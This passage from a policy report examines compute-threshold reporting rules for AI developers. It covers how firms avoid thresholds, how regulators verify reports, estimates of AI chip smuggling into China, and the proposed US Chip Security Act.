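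The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the 7 per cent cut. The 25 per cent increase is only marginally significant, and companies with no reporting plants supplied only about 50 of the 744 yearly observations. The tonnages are also hard to reconcile with a complete offset. An exempt plant that raised its emissions by 56 per cent, from 16,000 tons to just under 25,000, would add about 9,000 tons, while a 7 per cent cut at a plant emitting a million tons would save 70,000. The failure to find a company-wide effect may therefore partly reflect an imprecise estimate. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues still conclude that companies shifted emissions.

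Publishing emissions data seems to reduce emissions more than reporting it only to the regulator. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared US industrial sites with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. US emissions fell by 7.9 per cent after EPA published the first data in January 2012. Tomar found no significant fall in the two previous years, when firms were measuring their emissions and reporting them only to EPA. Sites with high emissions for their industry made larger cuts once they could see their competitors' figures. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (2026) compares disclosure rules in 45 countries and finds a similar fall of 7.5 per cent in emissions relative to companies' size or output.

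Reports on training runs and chip sales would mostly be confidential, so Tomar's evidence suggests that a government should not expect them to change what developers do. Confidentiality also removes one reason to avoid reporting, since only the authority would see the figures. But a developer still has a reason to stay below the threshold if it also triggers safety tests and other expensive duties, as it does in the EU.

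### What a developer gives up by staying below

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to get around, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. This is persuasive for a developer far above the threshold, but less so for one close to it. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. Cutting a run from 10^25 operations to 9 × 10^24 would then raise the error by

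(0.9)^−0.05 − 1 ≈ 0.5 per cent.

Cutting a training run from 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^24 would raise the model's loss by about 13 per cent, a large increase by the standards of the field. The developers most likely to shrink a run to stay under a threshold are therefore those that would only just exceed it, and they are seldom the ones an authority worries about most.

An authority could check whether a suspicious number of models fall just under the threshold, but only if it receives figures for models below the threshold. It could require a one-line notice from a lower level, say a third of the main threshold, and keep the expensive duties at the main threshold. It could also ask developers that stop reporting to explain why, as Massachusetts does. The greenhouse gas programme's exit rules also produce reports from below the threshold, because a plant that slips just under 25,000 tons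 has to keep reporting for years.

### Splitting transactions to avoid a report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer with $18,000 could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. US law deals with this in two ways.

Banks must add up the cash they know one person has deposited in a business day. Three deposits of $4,000 on the same day count as $12,000 and need a report, whatever the customer intended. For deposits spread over several days, Congress created the offence of structuring in 1986. Anyone who divides a transaction to avoid the report commits this crime, even if they earned the money legally and each part is below the threshold.

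Splitting a payment is an offence only if the purpose is to avoid a report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a person meant to avoid the report.

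The Internal Revenue Service also used the law to seize the bank accounts of innocent people who owned small shops and restaurants, because their regular deposits were just under $10,000. In 2014 it said it would generally stop doing this when the money came from a legal source, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019. A regular pattern below a threshold is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that someone is evading the rule.

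A similar offence for compute would cover a developer that splits up its work to avoid a report. It would mainly serve as a deterrent. A company's engineers, managers and lawyers would all have to go along with the plan, and their emails might provide the evidence of intent that is often missing in cash cases. US export rules already forbid transactions meant to evade them, so the idea is not new to chip companies.

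### Which activities to add together

Rules that add up related activity work without proof of intent, but the drafter has to decide what counts as related, which usually involves three choices.

- **Whose activity counts.** A rule can treat all companies under common ownership as one. This stops a company from dividing its activity among subsidiaries, but the parent then has to collect figures from all of them.
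- **Over what period.** Banks add up a day's cash and factories a year's emissions, while the EU counts a model's training over its whole life. A longer period leaves less room for splitting, but requires firms to keep older records.
- **What connects the activities.** They may share a site, a network, a customer or a finished product.

Which computing work or chips should be added together depends on what the authority wants to know. If a cloud company rents computers to 200 unrelated customers and each trains a model with 10^24 operations, the total is 2 × 10^26, but no customer has trained a large model. It makes more sense to add up all the work that goes into one model, wherever it takes place, when tracking training, and all the chips one corporate group holds when tracking ownership.

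The reporting firm also has to be able to find the figures. Only the developer can add up computing work spread over several cloud companies, so a duty to count everything that goes into a model has to fall on the developer.

### The same model for fewer operations

Even if every developer reported honestly, a fixed compute threshold would gradually change its meaning. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and ways to select data, so they need fewer operations to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year,

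compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

With a threefold improvement each year, a result that took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

two years later. About a month after that it falls below the EU threshold. A developer could then match the earlier model without having to notify the European Commission, unless the Commission designated its model for other reasons.

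The threefold figure is close to a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. They analysed more than 200 test results for language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. How long a threshold lasts depends heavily on where in that range the true figure falls.

| Time for the needed compute to halve | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years for a result that took 10^26 | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
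|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Even this range may understate the uncertainty. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and skills such as finding software flaws may improve at a different rate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that progress depends on scale. They could attribute less than a hundredfold of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to the innovations they tested on small models or found in other studies. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow. If this is right, developers with little compute have benefited less than the average rate suggests, and dangerous abilities may take longer to reach them.

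### More developers above the threshold

Efficiency gains let capable models fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper computing and larger budgets push more models above it. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute for leading models at about fourfold a year.

A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent utilisation. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

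By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. It estimated that very few, including xAI's Grok 3, were above 10^26. These counts rely on outside estimates because many developers no longer publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. It gives each range a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

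An authority could easily read 300 short notices, but examining 300 models closely would be much harder, especially if most of them were well behind the leaders.

### Abilities that training compute doesn't measure

Developers also improve models after the main run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might then perform like one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26. If the later training used 1 per cent of the main run's compute, the official total would still be about 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold.

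Heim and Koessler would not count this later training. They argue that it is small (usually about 1 per cent of the main run, and at most 14 per cent in the large models they knew of), that companies repeat it many times, and that the known relationship between compute and performance is based on the main run alone. The argument about size was reasonable in 2024 but is much weaker now. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Leaving out the reinforcement learning could halve the reported figure, so the EU and California have good reason to count it.

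Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when it answers a question. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 10^14 operations for an answer of 500 tokens. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes 10^16 operations, a hundred times as many. The answer to a hard problem is often much better as a result, though the training compute is the same. The user can also run the model many times and keep the best result, and the developer cannot predict this when it files a notice before training.

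This compute is at least expensive in large amounts, which limits how many people can use a model at full strength. An authority could learn something about it from cloud companies' reports, but a training threshold would not cover it.

Training a model on another model's outputs further weakens the link between counted compute and ability, because the EU total excludes the compute used to train the parent model. A small model trained this way may have abilities that its developer could not have produced with the counted compute alone. Counting all of the parent's compute would overstate the small model's abilities, because a few thousand sample answers do not pass on everything a large model can do. A simpler solution would be to ask developers which models' outputs they trained on. The authority could then look up the parent's report, if one exists.

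### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed number. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, which researchers in Abu Dhabi released in 2023. Applying the usual formula to the developers' published amounts of training text gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama, less than a fifth as many. Hooker also doubts that anyone can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain from more compute. She prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

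Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, but think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They want a threshold only as a first filter before testing. If a model turns out to be harmless, the authority can lift any precautions it imposed at the start. They also say her paper misrepresents some existing rules. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until a model is released.

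This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, at least if crossing one only means filing a short notice. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer look. Heim and Koessler leave some of those models to other laws. The European Commission can also partly remedy the problem by designating models below the threshold, but it must first learn that they exist.

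Hooker's examples mostly compare models from different years. When models are trained at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute still tend to be better. Her evidence is therefore a stronger argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years than against basing thresholds on compute.

### Thresholds on the company instead of the model

A third group would apply the threshold to companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for covering the few companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development. Some risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects its models from theft or uses them internally before release. A spending threshold would cover all of a covered company's models, including small ones trained on the outputs of larger ones, and nobody would have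 to decide which operations count as training.

Revenue is easier to check, because large companies already have audited accounts. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory with no product. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. A threshold based on revenue alone would also cover supermarkets and oil companies, so a rule has to combine it with some evidence that the company develops advanced AI. California does this by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold for the heaviest duties.

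A threshold based on research and development (R&D) spending would cover the start-up, but the level is hard to choose. At $2 an hour, $1 billion a year would pay for 500 million H100-hours, enough for about seven runs of 10^26 operations. If the threshold were set there, a company that did one such run for $140 million would be exempt if it spent little on other R&D. Companies also have some freedom in what they count as R&D, and the annual total may not be known until after the run is over.

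Supporters of compute thresholds can argue that such thresholds already separate companies by budget and also identify which model deserves attention. Supporters of company thresholds can respond that the dangerous model may not be the one that took the most compute. The two work well together for reporting. A company threshold can determine which developers must file regular reports on all their large projects, and a compute threshold can cover a newcomer that starts its first large run before it has much revenue or a long spending record.

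### Moving the threshold

A legislature can fix the threshold in the statute or let an agency change it. In the EU, Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Ansari notes that the article sets no formula or timetable, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the 10^25 threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. In California, only the legislature can change the law's definitions, but the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them.

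A formula would be more predictable, but whoever writes it would first have to decide what to keep constant. A threshold meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability has to fall as efficiency improves, while one meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise as their training runs grow. In the table, both thresholds start at 10^25, and we assume that efficiency improves threefold and the largest runs grow fourfold each year.

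| | Threshold that follows a fixed ability | Threshold that follows the largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

After two years the results differ by a factor of 144. The choice depends on the danger. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it remains dangerous even when better models exist, unless governments have improved their defences. This favours a falling threshold, though it would soon cover hundreds of developers. If the authority is mainly worried about abilities nobody has seen before, it can concentrate on the largest runs. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving a threshold in either direction, including how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

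Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run to date. In their median forecast, it would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a stable workload for a regulator. But a developer may not know how much compute its competitors have used, so the regulator would have to publish a figure at fixed intervals. The regulator would also need a reliable report of the largest run's compute, which the developer of that run may want to keep secret.

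Revising a threshold too late does harm whether it needs to be raised or lowered. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash dates from the early 1970s, and US prices have since risen nearly eightfold. Banks now file about 20 million cash reports a year, many of them on sums that, adjusted for inflation, would have been far too small to report when the rule began. A compute threshold can become outdated in a few years, so it should be reviewed sooner than most legislatures would normally require.

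## How would a regulator find a false or missing report?

A regulator can find a false report by comparing it with other records of the same activity. A missing report is harder to find, because the regulator must first learn from someone else's records, or from a measurement, that the activity took place. EPA has dealt with both problems for more than a decade. For compute, some of the necessary checks already work, but others exist only as designs.

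### How EPA checks a report

EPA checks greenhouse gas reports itself, whereas California's state programme makes firms hire an independent auditor. EPA's reporting software flags empty fields and implausible values while the firm is filling in the form. After the firm files, EPA runs further checks on whether the data are accurate, complete and consistent. It can compare the figures with the facility's earlier reports, with similar facilities, and with data from other government programmes.

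If a glassworks reports 50,000 tons one year and 5,000 the next, it may have shut a furnace or misplaced a decimal point. EPA asks the firm about the change, and the firm must explain why the figure is right or correct it and resubmit the report.

To find a firm that never filed a report, a regulator needs an outside list of firms that should have filed, which air permits and customs declarations can provide. Importers must declare their cargo to customs, so the government has a record of the goods even if the importer doesn't report them to EPA. In 2022 EPA settled with several refrigerant importers that had not reported their imports, for penalties of a few hundred thousand dollars each.

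These checks flag unusual figures, so a firm will usually pass them if it makes the same mistake every year and the rest of its industry makes it too.

### What methane measurements found

Methane from oil and gas equipment shows how large a shared mistake can be. Companies have long calculated much of it from standard factors:

reported emissions = number of devices × average emissions per device

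A valve that sticks open may release hundreds of times the average, but the reported figure doesn't change because it is based on the number of devices.

Lyon and colleagues (2015) combined measurements at oil and gas sites in the Barnett Shale, a gas field in Texas, with a count of the region's facilities. They estimated that the industry there released about 46,200 kilograms of methane an hour in October 2013. This was 2.7 times an estimate based on GHGRP reports, but only 1.5 times one based on the national Greenhouse Gas Inventory.

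The larger ratio overstates the error in the companies' reports. About 40 per cent of the emissions came from gathering stations, which compress gas from many wells, and the programme did not yet cover most of these. If none of these stations had reported, the other sources would still have released about 1.6 times the reported amount. Some of that would have come from small sites below the threshold.

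National studies usually compare their results with the Inventory. Alvarez and colleagues (2018) measured emissions at facilities from the ground and checked the results against aircraft data from areas that produce about 30 per cent of US gas. They estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60 per cent more than the Inventory figure.

Sherwin and colleagues (2024) used nearly a million aerial measurements of sites in six regions, which produced 52 per cent of onshore US oil and 29 per cent of gas. Emissions averaged about 3 per cent of gas production, roughly three times the Inventory's national rate. Regional rates ranged from 0.75 to 9.6 per cent, so the average depends heavily on which regions the researchers chose.

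In most of these surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of well sites released more than half of all well-site emissions. If 1 per cent of sites are responsible, an inspector who visits 50 sites at random has about a 60 per cent chance of visiting none of them. Aircraft can cover thousands of sites, which is why they found emissions that estimates based on standard factors had left out.

Compute reports would probably fail in a different way, with a developer leaving out a whole training run or a seller leaving out a whole shipment. Miscounting is a smaller risk, because a developer can count a run's operations almost exactly from its own logs, and a faulty chip does not perform a hundred times as many operations as a working one.

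### Which checks could work for compute

The American, European and British approaches to AI oversight have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and Ansari finds that none has an independent technical way to verify them. His paper rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Deployable" means that working systems exist, "near-term" means that engineering work remains but no basic research is needed, and "research" means that nobody has a working prototype.

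| Check | What it could reveal | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade records | Chips that entered a country without a report | Deployable |
| Site inspections | Chips missing from a declared site | Deployable |
| Power data | A large site in operation | Deployable for rough detection |
| Chip registry | A chip whose owner has changed | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | A chip that has left its approved country | Near-term |
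| Meters inside chips | Operations performed | Research |
| Proof of training | Whether a run matches its declaration | Research |

Satellite images would help most with missing reports, since an inspector can visit only the sites an authority knows about. The paper does not rate these images separately.

Inspections are more practical than they may sound, because an inspector does not have to count every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips with their serial numbers, and 5,000 are not there. If the inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all of them are present is

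0.95^(number of chips checked).

After the inspector has checked 59 chips, the chance of failing to detect the gap falls below 5 per cent. If only 100 chips were missing, the inspector would have to check about 3,000 for the same confidence. A small team could therefore find a large gap in a day, as long as the operator does not know in advance which chips the team will ask for. But the inspector would learn nothing about what the chips had computed.

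Proof of training is meant to help a regulator find false or missing reports. During a run, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and a record of the data used. An inspector later repeats a short stretch of the training from one saved version and checks that it produces the next. Ansari notes that researchers have yet to develop a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure. Confidential computing, another possible way to check a job, did not yet work across many H100s, and large training runs use thousands of them.

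Ansari also argues that built-in checks do not need to be impossible to defeat. They are good enough against a company if cheating costs more than complying, and against a government with its own laboratories if tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. This is a sensible standard for a reporting duty, because the authority mainly needs to know when to ask questions.

### How many chips have gone missing?

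AI chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how much ordinary sales and export records miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could complete about 80 training runs a year of 10^26 operations each.

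The researchers made two estimates and combined them. One started from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or missing. In simplified form, the calculation is

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips arrived, 141,000 did. With a detection rate of 25 per cent, the true total would be about 560,000. The total would be 180,000 if the rate were 80 per cent, and 1.4 million if it were 10 per cent. Epoch AI's fuller model gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

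Nobody knows the real detection rate. Epoch AI based its middle estimate of 25 per cent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The top of its range is 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a footnote.

The other estimate was the number of sellers in China's grey market multiplied by the number of chips each sells. Its median was 700,000 chips, with an even wider range, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

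Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The overlap is weaker confirmation than three independent estimates would give, because the *ChinaTalk* figure builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

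Trade records can confirm individual shipments but seem to show only a small part of the chip trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records and Chinese government documents. It identified $13.4 million of Nvidia processors on regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At $25,000 each, that would be about 540 chips.

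### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's estimate of 282,000 comes from two sets of allegations, one about servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. No court had ruled on either set when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026.

| Case | Hardware | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal, which indicates that the chips reached China |
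| Four people accused in November 2025 | 400 A100s | Criminal charges |
| Supermicro employees and others, March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Criminal charges |
| Three people accused on 25 March 2026 | 600 chips worth $170 million | Criminal charges |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips | Under investigation; denies wrongdoing |

The plea deal covers 0.6 per cent of Epoch AI's total. The November 2025 defendants allegedly made millions of dollars (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the headline figure, reached China,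 though other passages suggest they believe the share was at least half.

The figures for the 25 March case come from a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Pass the Chip Security Act*. They imply an oddly high price of about $283,000 a chip, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server. If the 600 items were servers, the case would involve 4,800 chips.

The Megaspeed allegation came from comparing two records. Press investigators found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have been in storage or lawfully resold, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed.

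The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Exporters generally need a licence to ship controlled goods to a company on this list. The department can add a company without going to court, so the listing is not a finding of guilt.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make companies show that exported chips are still where they should be. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades.

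The act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Unnamed people quoted by the Bloomberg reporter Eastland said that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package, and that negotiators had made only minimal changes to it and two related bills. Both chambers still had to vote on the package.

A June 2026 version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out the details, though the final wording may differ. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The department could choose among several kinds:

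- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another trusted firm that it can account for every chip
- location signals between the chip and a trusted server
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip to a country such as China

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company in Germany might only have to sign a statement, while an unfamiliar operator in a high-risk country might have to accept location checks.

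| Deadline | What the Commerce Department would do |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require the mechanisms |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to two years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

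If the act became law in December 2026, the first checks could start as late as December 2027, and stronger ones as late as December 2030. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first step and objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, so inspectors should also arrive at short notice, as nuclear inspectors do. The department could provide for such visits in its regulations, since nothing in the June text rules them out.

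The March text that Rehman quotes also said that the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, but the June text says only that the rule "may include" one. Without that duty, a failed check might stay in a company's files unless BIS asked for it.

The June text would also let the department keep a record of where every exported chip is and who is using it, and require designers, sellers and others to supply that information. The record would resemble the chip registry that researchers have proposed, but the department would not have to create it. It would cover only chips abroad, because the act exempts chips in the United States.

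### Can a chip report its own location?

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres a second,

greatest possible distance = 300,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Sanya, on China's southern island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The method can confirm that a chip is nearby, but it cannot prove that a chip has gone to China, because network delays can also make a reply slow. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a few dozen servers could cover the necessary locations for less than $1 million over several years.

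The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) opposed the bill in March, saying it would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology trade associations, including SIA, asked Congress to have the proposals evaluated with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before imposing any requirement. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already run on H100s. It added that companies make worldwide testing impossible if they oppose deployment until that testing is done.

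Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia privately disagreed with its trade association's doubts about whether chip tracking is feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Foster said the company's representatives responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is second-hand evidence from a supporter of the bill, but it fits what independent experts told Reuters in 2025, that the technology was readily available.

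Nvidia's later actions support it too. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that operators install to monitor their chips and that can show where each one is running. It was voluntary at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could simply decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, shortly before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said that it would require the software from neoclouds outside the United States. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.)

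Nvidia will use the software to verify chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, and plans its own physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a little over 1 per cent of the 7 million H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had sold outside China by October 2025.

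The association's objection is therefore strongest against a single worldwide mandate for location signals that resist tampering. It is weak against the June text as a whole, because that text lets the department rely on audits and signed statements and does not require it to order any physical change to the chips. The office of Senator Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, concedes that no tool is foolproof.

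A location check also cannot show whether a chip in Malaysia is training a model or whether its user is in Beijing. The November 2026 BIS rule addresses remote users by requiring sellers to ask about a data centre's customers.

### Penalties and the people to impose them

The maximum penalties differ widely. The American figures in the table include the inflation adjustments of January 2025.

| | EPA, greenhouse gas reports | BIS, export rules | European Commission, AI Act duties on general-purpose models |
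|---|---|---|---|
| Largest civil penalty or fine | About $124,000 a day for each violation | About $374,000 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| Prison | Up to two years for knowingly false or missing reports | Up to 20 years for wilful violations | None |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine for a missing notice or for false or misleading answers to its questions. In the United States, a firm that failed to file a greenhouse gas report for a whole year could in theory face a penalty of up to about $45 million, more than a hundred times what the refrigerant importers paid.

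BIS has recently come close to imposing its maximum penalty. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, twice the $126 million value of the goods that reached China without a licence. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million.

Even a penalty of this size may not deter smuggling if the chance of detection is low. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so smuggling $100 million worth of chips might bring a gain of $50 million to $100 million before costs. If the penalty is $200 million and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, a company's expected penalty is $50 million, the low end of that range. Raising the chance of detection to 50 per cent would double the expected penalty to $100 million. Individuals also have to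 weigh the threat of prison.

Better detection requires staff, and experts told Congress and S&P Global (2026) in April that export control was short of people. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained" and says this has made cracking down on smuggling almost impossible. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, less than a twentieth of the Applied Materials penalty. The estimate covers regulations, licences, reports to Congress and the search for unlicensed exporters, but does not mention a team to inspect data centres abroad.

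The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, says it employs more than 125 people. Many of them work on other tasks, such as research funding and industrial policy. Still, so few developers are above the EU threshold that the office can question each one, whereas EPA has to rely on software to sort through more than 8,000 reports.

More staff would not remove every delay. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to the Entity List about a year later.
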